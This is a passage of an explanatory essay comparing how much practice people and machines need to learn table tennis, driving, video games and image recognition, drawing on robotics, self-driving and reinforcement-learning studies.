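D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained each of the basic forehand and backhand networks for about 2.4 billion simulation steps. They do not state how much time a step represents, but the networks sent the arm 50 commands a second. If each step corresponds to one command, 2.4 billion steps are about 13,300 hours of play, or nearly 13 years at an elite player's 20 hours a week. If the simulator took ten steps for each command, the total would be about 1,300 hours. The training ran on 6,000 simulations in parallel, so even on the higher estimate each covered little more than two hours of play.

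The robot played at the level of an intermediate human, who might have practised for two hours a week over two years, or about 200 hours. On these assumptions, learning a single basic stroke took the robot roughly 6 to 60 times as many hours as the person had spent learning the whole game. Each specialised skill took a further 300 million to 1.2 billion steps. A simulated hour also contains more strokes than a real one, because no time is spent fetching the ball.

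If only real balls are counted, the robot needed less practice than a person. Someone who hits a ball every five seconds would hit the robot's 17,600 real balls in about 24 hours, an eighth of the intermediate player's practice. The robot's simulated practice was much longer than a person's practice, and the simulated hours better reflect how slowly the network learns.

The amount of practice other robots needed varies even more. *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning for High-Speed Table Tennis Robots* (2026) lists earlier systems that needed about 50,000 practice interactions, 200,000 simulated interactions and 1.5 million time steps, and calls sample efficiency a key bottleneck. Its own method starts with slow balls and works up to fast ones. *HITTER* (2025) cites a robot that learned to rally from scratch in fewer than 200 trials. A person could practice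 that much in about a quarter of an hour, so a machine can learn a narrow version of the task from a human amount of data, though rallying is much easier than winning matches.

### Ace and the professionals

Sony's Ace, a purpose-built arm with eight joints, is the strongest table-tennis robot so far. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that it won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals. In December 2025 an improved version won three of four matches, losing only to a professional.

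Ace beat eight of nine professionals in spring 2026, according to Mukai and colleagues, who work for Sony. The Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano, whom it beat, said Ace would rank among the top ten women and around 50th among men. A peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* reported the April 2025 matches, but the 2026 results are so far Sony's own account.

Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation, partly by playing against itself, and then used them on the real robot without further training. According to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, the simulated exercises started from situations in recorded human play. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated how well the playing network was doing. The critic received the exact state of the simulated ball, while the playing network received only imperfect measurements like those from real cameras. With this better-informed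 critic, the playing network learned to combine its measurements and anticipate the ball's path. Because the arm is symmetrical, the network could also learn from a mirror image of every exercise.

Sony AI's account of the project gives no total for the simulated practice, so Ace's training can't be converted into years of play in the same way. It describes five years of development, much of it spent on making the simulator more accurate. Real matches helped with this because, as Ace improved, stronger opponents hit harder shots that exposed new errors in the simulator. The team discovered only recently that the simulator slowed very fast balls too much, so some returns that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality.

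How much of Ace's success comes from skill is debatable. The Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) reports that Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told the Associated Press that the team kept Ace's speed and reach comparable to a trained athlete's so that it would have to win by playing well. The pattern of points partly supports him. People tended to win points with shots that were stronger than their average, whereas Ace's winning shots were much like its others. But Ace responds in about 20 milliseconds, less than a tenth of a human player's delay, and it measures spin directly. A person with the same advantages would presumably need much less skill at prediction.

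Humanoid robots are well behind at table tennis. HITTER, a humanoid from 2025, exchanged 106 consecutive shots with a person. *Un robot humanoide que juega al tenis de mesa bastante decentemente* (Alvy, 2025) compares it to a decent beginner. HITTER uses mathematical models to predict the ball's path and reinforcement learning to control its whole body, which has to stay balanced during the swing.

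The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing held their first table-tennis competition in August 2026. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that twelve teams entered and that a joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final. Another humanoid rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning at the opening ceremony, but a demonstration rally is little evidence of how it would do in a match. The competing robots tracked the ball with ten cameras placed around the table rather than with onboard cameras, according to *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (Global Times, 2026).

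### What the robot has and what the person has

Engineers supply more than external cameras. DeepMind's robot received the ball's position and speed as numbers 125 times a second, and a motion-capture system tracked the opponent's racket. A person has to extract the same information from a moving image while running about. Both robots also played at a fixed table under controlled conditions, with physical models that engineers had tuned to the ball and racket. Neither robot had to work out the aim of the game by watching it.

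An adult beginner has spent years reaching, throwing and catching, and already has good control of the arm that holds the racket. To measure learning from the beginning, researchers may exclude people with relevant experience. Goode and Magill's 1986 experiment on badminton serves, as Hall and colleagues describe it, excluded anyone who had played a racquet sport. A person can also act on a coach's advice, such as "watch for the underspin", whereas DeepMind's robot could not use such advice during a match.

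Dwarkesh Patel claims in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. He gives no measurements, but if he is right, much of what people know about movement carries over to a body they have never used.

### A second sport

D'Ambrosio et al. and Sony AI each describe a robot that learned only table tennis. Their results don't show whether knowing table tennis would help either robot learn tennis or badminton faster, or how learning another sport would affect its table tennis.

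There is some evidence of forgetting within a single sport. An earlier DeepMind robot continued to learn during real play and took six hours to learn to cooperate with one person. It also forgot some of what it had learned in simulation, probably because one person plays a much narrower range of shots than the simulator produces. D'Ambrosio and colleagues responded by training the strokes entirely in simulation. They list avoiding catastrophic forgetting first among their reasons for giving each skill its own network. Van de Ven and colleagues consider this arrangement naive, though here each new skill started from a copy of an older one and so benefited from it.

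The researchers also found a less demanding way to protect an old skill. Some of their networks returned underspin well but struggled with topspin (forward spin) on the real robot, because the racket's rubber responded differently to the two. The researchers added a small set of new weights to these networks and trained only those weights, using only topspin balls. The networks became better at returning topspin and could still return underspin. The method seems to have worked well for this adjustment, but topspin and underspin returns are far more alike than two sports are. The team never managed to train a single network that could return serves with a wide range of spin.

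Ace's critic used a technique from GT Sophy, Sony's program for the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Peter Dürr, who led the Ace project, had not expected the technique to work on a physical robot. The engineers carried the idea over, but Ace still had to learn its strokes from the beginning.

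## Learning to drive

Driving requires less physical precision than table tennis but more judgement. A driver usually has a second or more to react, but has to interpret signs, weather and the intentions of strangers, and one mistake can kill someone. The driving test marks a definite level of skill, so researchers can ask how much practice people needed to reach it, although becoming a safe driver takes longer.

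### From the first lesson to safe driving

British learners practise for much longer than Dwarkesh Patel's figure of 20 hours. The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026) cites studies in which people who had passed the test reported averaging 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and 13 to 20 hours with family or friends. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the test, used to publish corresponding averages of 45 and 22 hours, according to the insurer Collingwood's guide *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need*. DVSA withdrew those figures in early 2026 while the government consulted on a minimum learning period, according to its *Consultation launched on introducing a Minimum Learning Period*.

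*Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) reports a slightly higher figure from a government-funded trial, in which learners who received no extra help recalled about 76 hours of practice. These figures are all averages of what people remembered, and individuals vary a lot, but 50 to 76 hours is a reasonable range for an average British learner. Twenty hours may be enough to control a car on a quiet road.

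New licence holders are not yet as safe as experienced drivers. Official British statistics break down the risk by age. In 2024, drivers aged 17 to 24 suffered 127 deaths or serious injuries per billion miles, compared with 60 for drivers aged 25 to 29, 39 for those aged 30 to 35, and 24 for those aged 56 to 60, the safest group. The statistics can't show how quickly new drivers' crash risk falls in the months after the test, because the government does not link collision records to licence records for statistical purposes.

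Some of young drivers' extra risk comes from their youth rather than from being new to driving. In evidence to Parliament, the Department for Transport reported that police officers were more likely to attribute young drivers' crashes to loss of control, inexperience, speed, or careless and hurried driving. The first two are mostly failures of skill, while the others have more to do with temperament. Inexperience also raises risk on its own, since new drivers of all ages are more likely to crash.

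Weekley and colleagues surveyed drivers during their first year after the driving test. Those who drove more had more crashes, but extra miles added less risk as drivers gained experience. People therefore keep learning as they drive after the test, but the usual count of practice hours excludes that driving.

The trial also tested whether teaching could replace some of this experience. The researchers offered randomly chosen learners an app for logging practice, online training in spotting hazards, or a course on driving safely. None of the three groups reported fewer crashes than the learners who received no offer. Few people took up the offers, so the result is weak evidence about whether the training itself works. But crash rates among young new drivers have fallen in countries that require a minimum learning period, according to the Department for Transport.

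### How engineers build a driving system

The traditional design for a self-driving car divides driving into three parts. *Perception* uses the car's sensors to locate the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. *Prediction* estimates where the vehicles and pedestrians will go, and *planning* chooses a path that avoids them. Engineers can test each part separately, but an error in one part carries over into the next. If perception misclassifies a cyclist as a signpost, prediction will treat the cyclist as a fixed object.

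The alternative is to train one network *end to end*, so that it turns sensor readings directly into driving decisions. Alex Kendall founded the British company Wayve in 2017 to replace the hand-engineered design with this approach (Sequoia Capital, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*). According to Fortune (2024), the driving system that Tesla was then introducing was somewhat similar to Wayve's.

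An end-to-end network can learn from recordings of people driving by predicting what the driver did next from the car's sensor data at each moment. This works well for ordinary driving, but recordings contain few emergencies. A network that copies careful drivers also gets little practice at recovering from mistakes they don't make.

Simulation can supply the missing practice. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, trains its system on billions of simulated miles, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The simulator is a learned world model that generates matching images and distance measurements. Tesla also trains its system in a world model, learned from its customers' video.

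A network can learn a very basic form of driving from about as much data as a person needs. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes an early Wayve system that could drive around the block after the company's staff had collected less than 40 hours of driving data in Cambridge. Most British learners need more time than that to pass the driving test, but driving around the block is much easier than passing the test. Similarly, the table tennis robot learned to rally in fewer than 200 trials.

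### Miles in service are not training data

Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its system switched on, according to the LessWrong essay, but a person has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel, and Waymo (2026) reports that they had driven 270 million miles this way by the end of June 2026.

Such totals consist mainly of miles driven by systems that had already been trained, though comparisons with human learners often treat them as the amount of practice the machines needed. Unlike a person, who learns from a near miss, the network does not adjust its weights after each journey. Engineers may later select some recordings for training, but an uneventful mile on a familiar road teaches the network very little.

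The total miles Waymo's cars have driven can overstate how much practice the system needed to become this safe. Waymo (2026) calculated in March that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers across 170 million miles. By the September report, the cars had driven another 100 million miles, and the reduction was still 82 per cent. They must therefore have been about this safe before they drove most of the extra miles, unless changes in where they drove or in the method of comparison hid an improvement.

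Service miles can also understate the amount of training. They leave out the recordings of human drivers, the test drives before a service opened and all the simulated driving. One rare event on a real road may become thousands of simulated exercises. Service miles could thus be much larger or much smaller than the training experience, and they aren't a good estimate of either its real or its simulated part.

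### Comparing drivers at the same level

The other problem is that the drivers in these comparisons have reached different levels of skill.

| Driver | Known driving experience | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Early Wayve system | Under 40 hours of collected data | Can drive around the block |
| New British licence holder | About 50 to 76 hours of practice | Can drive alone, with a higher crash risk than experienced drivers |
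| Tesla's system | 10 billion miles in service | Drives while a person watches |
| Waymo's system | 270 million miles in service and billions of simulated miles | Drives alone in chosen areas, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers |

Waymo's September figures for five metropolitan areas imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025 over the same distance on the same roads. The company also calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. If these figures are right, Waymo's system drives much more safely than the average driver in those places, whereas a newly qualified driver is probably less safe than average.

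Waymo did the analysis itself, and learning is only part of the reason its cars have a better safety record than human drivers. The cars don't get drunk, tired or distracted, as some drivers in the human average do. They also have a narrower task, because Waymo decides where they operate. It serves only 24 square miles of Las Vegas, for example, while a person with a licence may drive anywhere in the country.

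Tesla's miles are harder to compare because the person supervising can prevent a crash that the system would have caused. A crash rate for supervised driving measures how safe the person and the system are together. It can't show whether the system alone has reached the level of a new licence holder, or how much data it would need to get there.

### Taking a trained driver to a new country

A fairer test of sample efficiency measures how much more data a machine that can already drive needs in order to drive somewhere new. Needing less data because of earlier learning is called forward transfer, and people are very good at it. Great Britain allows most new residents with a foreign licence to drive for up to 12 months before they need a British one, and does not require them to take lessons in driving on the left.

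Wayve took its British driving system to the United States in October 2024. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that, with no American training data, the system at first drove worse than it did in Britain. Training on 100 hours of American data improved its performance fivefold, and another 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement. The system had to learn to drive on the right, handle four-way stops, turn right at red lights and join motorways from short slip roads.

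In a press release published by Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, Wayve claims that the system was then approaching its level in Britain. Neither account explains what the improvement figures measure, so a 40-fold gain could still have left the system needing frequent help from its safety driver. The system had not reached the level of an unsupervised driver in Britain either.

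Five hundred hours is very little compared with most totals for self-driving cars, and Wayve's staff collected it in eight weeks. It is still about seven times as much driving as a British learner does before the test. Prior training made the system learn much faster, but apparently not as fast as a person with driving experience. Someone who already drives in Britain would presumably need far less than 500 hours to drive competently in America.

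Without any German training data, Wayve's system did three times as well on its first drives in Germany as on its first drives in America. Wayve attributes this to the greater variety of its training data. The system may also have done better partly because Germans drive on the right, which it had already learned to do in America.

In Japan, where people drive on the left, Wayve's system completed its first drives on the first day, according to UKTN (2025). Its performance on Wayve's own measure doubled within a month. EVMagz reports that 1 per cent of the training data was Japanese at that stage, and 2 per cent after three months. A small percentage of a very large collection can still be many hours of driving, so these figures don't show that the system learned Japanese driving from little data.

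The version of the system developed over those three months improved in Britain, Germany and the United States as well as in Japan. This is good evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show that Wayve has solved catastrophic forgetting, because the company trains on data from several countries together rather than in sequence. It found that a mixture worked better in every region than local data alone.

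Wayve has also tested a single version of the system in many places without retraining it. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the system drove for more than 10,000 hours over 90 days in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia. Wayve had no earlier data from 14 per cent of the cities, and only sparse data from other companies for a further 47 per cent. By 2026 the number of cities had passed 500, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve.

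These drives show that the system can operate in places it has never seen. A safety driver was present throughout, much as an instructor sits ready to brake during a human learner's first lesson. Wayve's account doesn't include how often the safety driver had to take over, so the drives are weaker evidence of how well the system performs in those places.

Changing vehicles is a similar test. Wayve's system drove a new type of vehicle eight times better than at first after training on 100 hours of data from it. Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, claims that its system moved to a new Volvo lorry without any new real or simulated data. An experienced driver usually starts driving an unfamiliar hire car within a few minutes.

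Waymo has also expanded quickly. It was serving 11 American cities by April 2026, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). Within about a week in October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five cities. Its system clearly doesn't need to learn to drive from scratch in each city. But the announcements don't include how much local driving Waymo's engineers recorded beforehand, so we can't compare it with Wayve's 500 hours.

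### Does earlier experience explain the gap?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel claims that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's sixteen years before the first lesson. He gives no figures for the companies' training data. The claim can be checked roughly against the miles their cars have driven, though miles driven are not the same as training data.

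At an average of 25 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles would take 400 million hours to drive, or about 4,300 times the teenager's 93,000 waking hours, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's 270 million miles would take 10.8 million hours, or about 116 times the teenager's waking hours. Waymo's total reaches the bottom of Patel's range only if it includes at least two billion simulated miles. The size of the gap depends on whether to count Tesla's mostly uneventful miles and Waymo's simulated ones.

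The LessWrong essay offers two explanations for the gap. The first is that people don't learn to drive in 30 hours, but are "fine-tuned on driving" after roughly two decades of pretraining. This does not answer Patel, whose comparison already includes those years. The essay's author later wrote that the line was aimed at people who leave those years out.

The second explanation is that the network has to fit on a computer in the car. According to the essay, Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights if each takes up four bits and nothing else needs the space. The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If one synapse counts as one weight, the brain is more than 4,000 times larger than a network that fills the car's memory. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance,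 so the small network in the car needs more.

This probably explains some of the difference, but it is hard to say how much because, as the essay acknowledges, nobody knows how many weights are equivalent to a synapse. The limit also applies only to the finished network. Engineers can train a much larger network in a data centre and then train the small one to imitate it, a common technique called distillation. If size were the main obstacle, the large network could learn from relatively little real driving and then provide as many examples as the small one needed. Tesla and Waymo may have had little reason to try this, since their cars collect data anyway.

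The essay also argues that each onboard computer limits how reliable a car can become, and that self-driving may need better hardware. Waymo's safety record suggests that an onboard computer can already support better-than-average driving within limited areas. The limit may still matter for a car that has to drive anywhere. The essay doesn't state how much memory Waymo's computer has.

In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the essay discusses, agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data. He proposes a different comparison. To match the teenager's earlier experience, a general-purpose learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing games, watching videos and reading books. It would then get 30 hours of practice in real cars, with minimal instruction, and would have to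 drive as well as a person.

Byrnes argues that no known program could do this. If one could, he thinks somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. His test removes the main explanation for the machine's disadvantage, since both learners get a long period of general experience. The test is also much harder than what Wayve has achieved, because Wayve's system had learned from a large amount of driving before it went to America, whereas the program in Byrnes's test would have to turn general knowledge into driving skill.

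However, nobody has run the test, so the lack of such a car is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be. The companies want safe cars as soon as possible, so they have no commercial reason to limit themselves to 30 hours of driving data. Eighteen years of virtual experience might also take a lot of computing power. Byrnes doesn't think cost or the size of the car's computer explains why nobody has done it, but he doesn't give his reasons in that exchange.

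After 30 hours, most British learners could not pass the driving test, and even those who could would not be as safe as experienced drivers. A fair comparison would therefore require the machine to match a new driver, rather than Waymo's present safety record.

The essay's author concedes that researchers are still missing a few ideas about how to train a world model that lets a machine learn new skills as it goes along, but gives a 60 per cent chance that existing methods could produce a human-level driver from about two years of varied real driving. The system would be a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that plans inside a learned world model, and would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's car computer has.

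Two years of driving at eight hours a day is about 5,800 hours, which is nearly 200 times what Byrnes allows but far less than 18 years of general experience. If the author is right, such a machine could learn to drive from less total experience than an 18-year-old has had and still fail Byrnes's test because it needed too many hours of driving.

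## New games, puzzles and objects under controlled conditions

Earlier experience complicates comparisons of people and machines at reading, table tennis or driving. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing both on something neither has encountered, such as an unfamiliar video game or an invented object. People still bring general knowledge to these tests, but in a game researchers can remove the cues that make this knowledge useful and measure how much slower people become.

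### Fifteen minutes of Atari

Old Atari console games are a standard test for reinforcement learning programs. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited 127 people online and had each spend at least 15 minutes playing one of four games that was new to them. The players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar.

People scored better than random play within a minute. On three of the four games, they reached the score of a professional games tester who had practised for two hours. On every game, they took only a few minutes to pass the score that DDQN, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, had reached after 115 hours of play. If "a few minutes" means five, the network had practised about 1,400 times as long.

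On two of the games, Frostbite and Venture, people also beat the score the network reached after 920 hours. The researchers had chosen those two because people do better at them in the long run, and the other two because the network does. The human curves also show each player's best score so far, which makes people look somewhat better than an average would. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also unfair because people start with a working visual system, while the network has to learn to see.

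The researchers then used the video game Frostbite to study why people learn so quickly. Ordinary beginners scored an average of 356 points in their first attempt. Those who first watched a decent player for 86 seconds scored 1,144, and those who read the original instruction manual scored 1,848. Players normally needed about five minutes of practice to do that well. The manual didn't specify which keys to press at which moment, so its readers must have used it to form an idea of how the game worked.

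Blurring the animals beyond recognition made no significant difference (417 points), probably because knowledge of real birds is little help with Frostbite's birds, which can push the player around. The water, ice floes and igloos also remained easy to recognise.

### Taking knowledge away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed people's usual cues much more thoroughly. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They changed the game's appearance in several ways but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version. Nobody told them the goal, and they had up to 30 minutes to finish.

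| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders that also all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
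| Coloured blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No useful visual cues about objects | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key or a spike is saved people a couple of minutes. Nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. More general assumptions mattered more. People expect anything that stands out from the background to be worth investigating, and things that look alike to behave alike. Without either of these assumptions, players took about four times as long as in the original game.

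In the hardest version, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

Even these players started with considerable prior knowledge. They knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves the character left. Changing either of these in the original game raised the average time to about three minutes. They could also find their way around a space and, as the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency points out, expected objects to keep existing. The researchers built one more version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard themselves, even after playing earlier versions hundreds of times, but did not test it on anyone else.

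In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish when it looked normal and 6,500 when the researchers had disguised its objects. A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million for either version. Disguising the objects reduced people's advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If removing all the visual cues slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, the program would still need about 120 times as many key presses as they would.

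That last figure is a rough extrapolation between two different games, and the program dates from 2017. But it suggests that visual knowledge explains a good part of people's advantage over such programs and leaves a large part unexplained. The rest could come from the knowledge people kept, a better way of learning, or both.

Dubey and colleagues also used the program to check that the disguised games weren't simply more visually complex. Its speed did not change significantly when they hid the objects' meaning, added decoys or disguised the platforms. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, and then it took nearly twice as long. They attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which is built on the assumption that similar patterns mean similar things.

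Prior knowledge can also make people explore too little. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it happened to reach prizes hidden in space that looked empty.

### Giving knowledge to a machine

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, building some of this knowledge into EMPA, a program that learns the rules of simple video games. They tested it on 90 games, many of them variants of one another, and compared it with 300 people who each played six. Everyone saw only coloured blocks, and the researchers shuffled the colours between players so that red, for example, did not always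 mean danger.

EMPA starts by assuming that a game consists of objects of different kinds. Each kind may stay still, move at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid something. Objects affect each other only when they touch, in one of 14 ways, such as pushing, destroying or picking up. The player wins or loses when no objects of a certain kind are left. With ten kinds of object, these assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games.

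The program favours the possible rules that best explain what it has observed. To learn more, it plans moves that bring together two kinds of object it has never observed touching. Once it has a good guess at the rules, it simulates sequences of moves to look for one that wins, or at least reaches a useful intermediate step, such as picking up a key.

The researchers measured learning efficiency as the share of a game's levels that a player won, multiplied by the number of levels won per move. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of the games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where players push boxes into holes, people and EMPA could win all five levels in under 1,000 moves. DDQN needed 250,000 moves to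 win the first two levels and never won the rest.

Most people finished a game within 1,000 moves, when DDQN was still trying actions at random. Tsividis and colleagues therefore do not treat DDQN as a serious competing explanation of human learning. They use the gap to estimate how much built-in knowledge could speed up learning, which on these games may be by as much as a thousandfold.

EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of the objects, their positions and their contacts, so it did not have to interpret a picture. The games were also all written in the same simple language that EMPA used for its guesses about the rules, so it could in principle express the rules of each game. The researchers leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits its assumptions less well. When they replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random exploration, its knowledge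 about objects was not enough, and it failed badly on games that required a long sequence of steps before any reward.

Commenters on the LessWrong essay disagree about what EMPA implies for neural networks. One objects that EMPA isn't a neural network, so it provides no evidence about why neural networks learn slowly. Another replies that EMPA shows a standard inference method matching people once it has suitable assumptions, so people may not need a special learning method either. The reply is convincing for these games, but it doesn't explain how a neural network could acquire such assumptions or how much data that would take.

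### Learning with a world model

EMPA's designers supplied the general form of the rules. Other programs make much weaker assumptions and learn a world model as a neural network. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that does this for both video games and simulated robots.

1. *Collect experience.* The program plays the real game for a while and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
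2. *Fit a predictor.* One network condenses each screen into a short list of numbers. Another uses that list and a possible action to predict the next list and the reward. Training reduces the difference between these predictions and what actually happened.
3. *Practise on imagined outcomes.* The program picks several possible actions and uses the predictor to follow their consequences a few steps ahead. It spends more of its simulations on the actions that look best. In tasks with continuous movements, it also includes some actions that it would not normally choose, in case one of them is better.
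4. *Act and learn from the search.* It takes the best action it found. It also trains one network to suggest such actions immediately and another to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. Then it collects more experience and repeats the cycle.

The program also uses a form of replay, returning to recordings of old games and searching again with its improved predictor, so it can learn something new from them. The main risk is that small errors in the predictor add up as it predicts further ahead. Wang and colleagues suspect that predicting 15 steps ahead, as the rival program DreamerV3 does, may be too far.

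A common test allows a program 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. According to the LessWrong essay, EfficientZero V2's average score was 2.43 times the human benchmark and its median was 1.29 times, counting only points above random play for both. It beat the benchmark in 15 games. A few very high scores raise the average, such as about 62,000 points in Asterix against a person's 8,500, so the median is a better guide to a typical game.

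The program did very badly on some of the other games. It scored about 100 points in Private Eye, compared with nearly 70,000 for a person, and about 2,000 in Seaquest, compared with 42,000. The human benchmark was better than every neural network in the comparison on nine games, including these two. Most of the nine games offer few rewards or require the player to explore a large maze. The program mainly did well at fast games that reward the player often, where even clumsy play earns some rewards to learn from.

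If the human benchmark is the tester in the 2017 study, the tester and EfficientZero V2 each had two hours of practice on each game. Ordinary people often needed much less. On Frostbite, they reached the tester's score within 15 minutes, while EfficientZero V2 was below the human benchmark after two hours. A world model can bring a program to human level on many games with a human amount of play, but people learn some games much faster.

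A reward for visiting unfamiliar places can help a program explore. The LessWrong essay cites Agent57, which used such a reward and beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a larger Atari set, though without the two-hour limit. So neural networks can learn these games, and the remaining difficulty is learning them from little play.

The Dreamer programs use a world model mainly to train a playing network on long stretches of imagined play, rather than to search before each action. Hafner and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested DreamerV3 on Minecraft, where a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before mining a diamond. Every copy they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without learning from human play. If a step is one of Minecraft's 20 updates a second, that is nearly 1,400 hours of play. Experienced players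 take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, but they have already learned the game, so comparing the two figures does not measure sample efficiency.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model on about 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, then trained the playing network inside that model. Dreamer 4 was the first program to get diamonds without practicing in the real game, though this does not mean it could get them reliably. It also clearly outperformed an earlier OpenAI program that had used 100 times as much data.

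With the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings, the model learned most of what it could learn with them for every hour about how actions change the game. This is useful because video without these inputs is much easier to find. But 2,500 hours is about five months of waking life at 16 hours a day, and all the recordings came from people who already knew how to play.

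### Whether imagined games count as practice

Steven Byrnes, who proposed the driving test with 18 years of virtual experience, objects to calling such programs sample-efficient when comparing them with people. His example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the other 39,999,900 in simulation, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns.

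He adds that people can't get much extra practice from imagined games. Someone who plays chess in their head is paying little attention to anything else, so imagined experience mostly replaces real experience. A program can run its imagined games on more or faster computers without losing time for real ones. Byrnes accepts the smaller count for engineers who have plenty of computing power and little data.

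One commenter replies that people may also run simulations, mostly unconsciously and perhaps much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible but does not explain why in that exchange. If the commenter is right, people also practice more than they appear to, but the commenter doesn't show that people simulate nearly as many games as these programs do.

EfficientZero V2 shows that a neural network can reach human level on many games from two hours of real play. But it processes those two hours many times over, so the result doesn't establish that it learns from each experience as effectively as a person. The LessWrong essay accepts much of this, and predicts that most further gains in sample efficiency will require more computation for each real example.

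AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how much play a program can train on when real games are easy to produce. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 human games, or roughly 18.5 years of play at about ten minutes per game. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league.

DeepMind's paper does not give the amount of self-play in years. The essay's estimate of 13,300 years is based on 12 learners that each processed about 50,000 steps a second. Training used each step twice, which leaves about 25,000 new steps a second per learner. A step lasted 0.369 seconds of game time on average, so the learners together processed about 110,700 seconds of new play (12 × 25,000 × 0.369) every second. Over 44 days, that comes to about 13,300 years, or about 1,100 years per learner.

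A figure of 60,000 years is also cited. Counting the repeated steps would raise the essay's estimate to only 26,600 years, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure must rest on other assumptions, such as a longer step or a different count of the programs that took part. The essay's estimate is easier to check because the essay shows the calculation.

By comparison, the essay estimates that a person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year of play. That is a lower level than Grandmaster, so a ratio of 13,300 to one would exaggerate the gap. AlphaStar also predates the more sample-efficient programs described above.

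### Learning to recognise invented objects

Researchers can match conditions for people and networks more closely in image recognition, because they can show both the same pictures and start with a network already trained to recognise images. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, generated three families of strange-looking objects by simulating growth and evolution. People and networks had to learn to sort the objects by family from 36 training images.

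They went through the 36 images six times and were told the right answer after each image. After every round, they took a test on 51 new images without feedback. The six networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Learner | Final or best score on training images | Final or best score on new images |
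|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 75% |
| Three older networks | 92% | 75% |
| Three newer networks | 96% | 83% |

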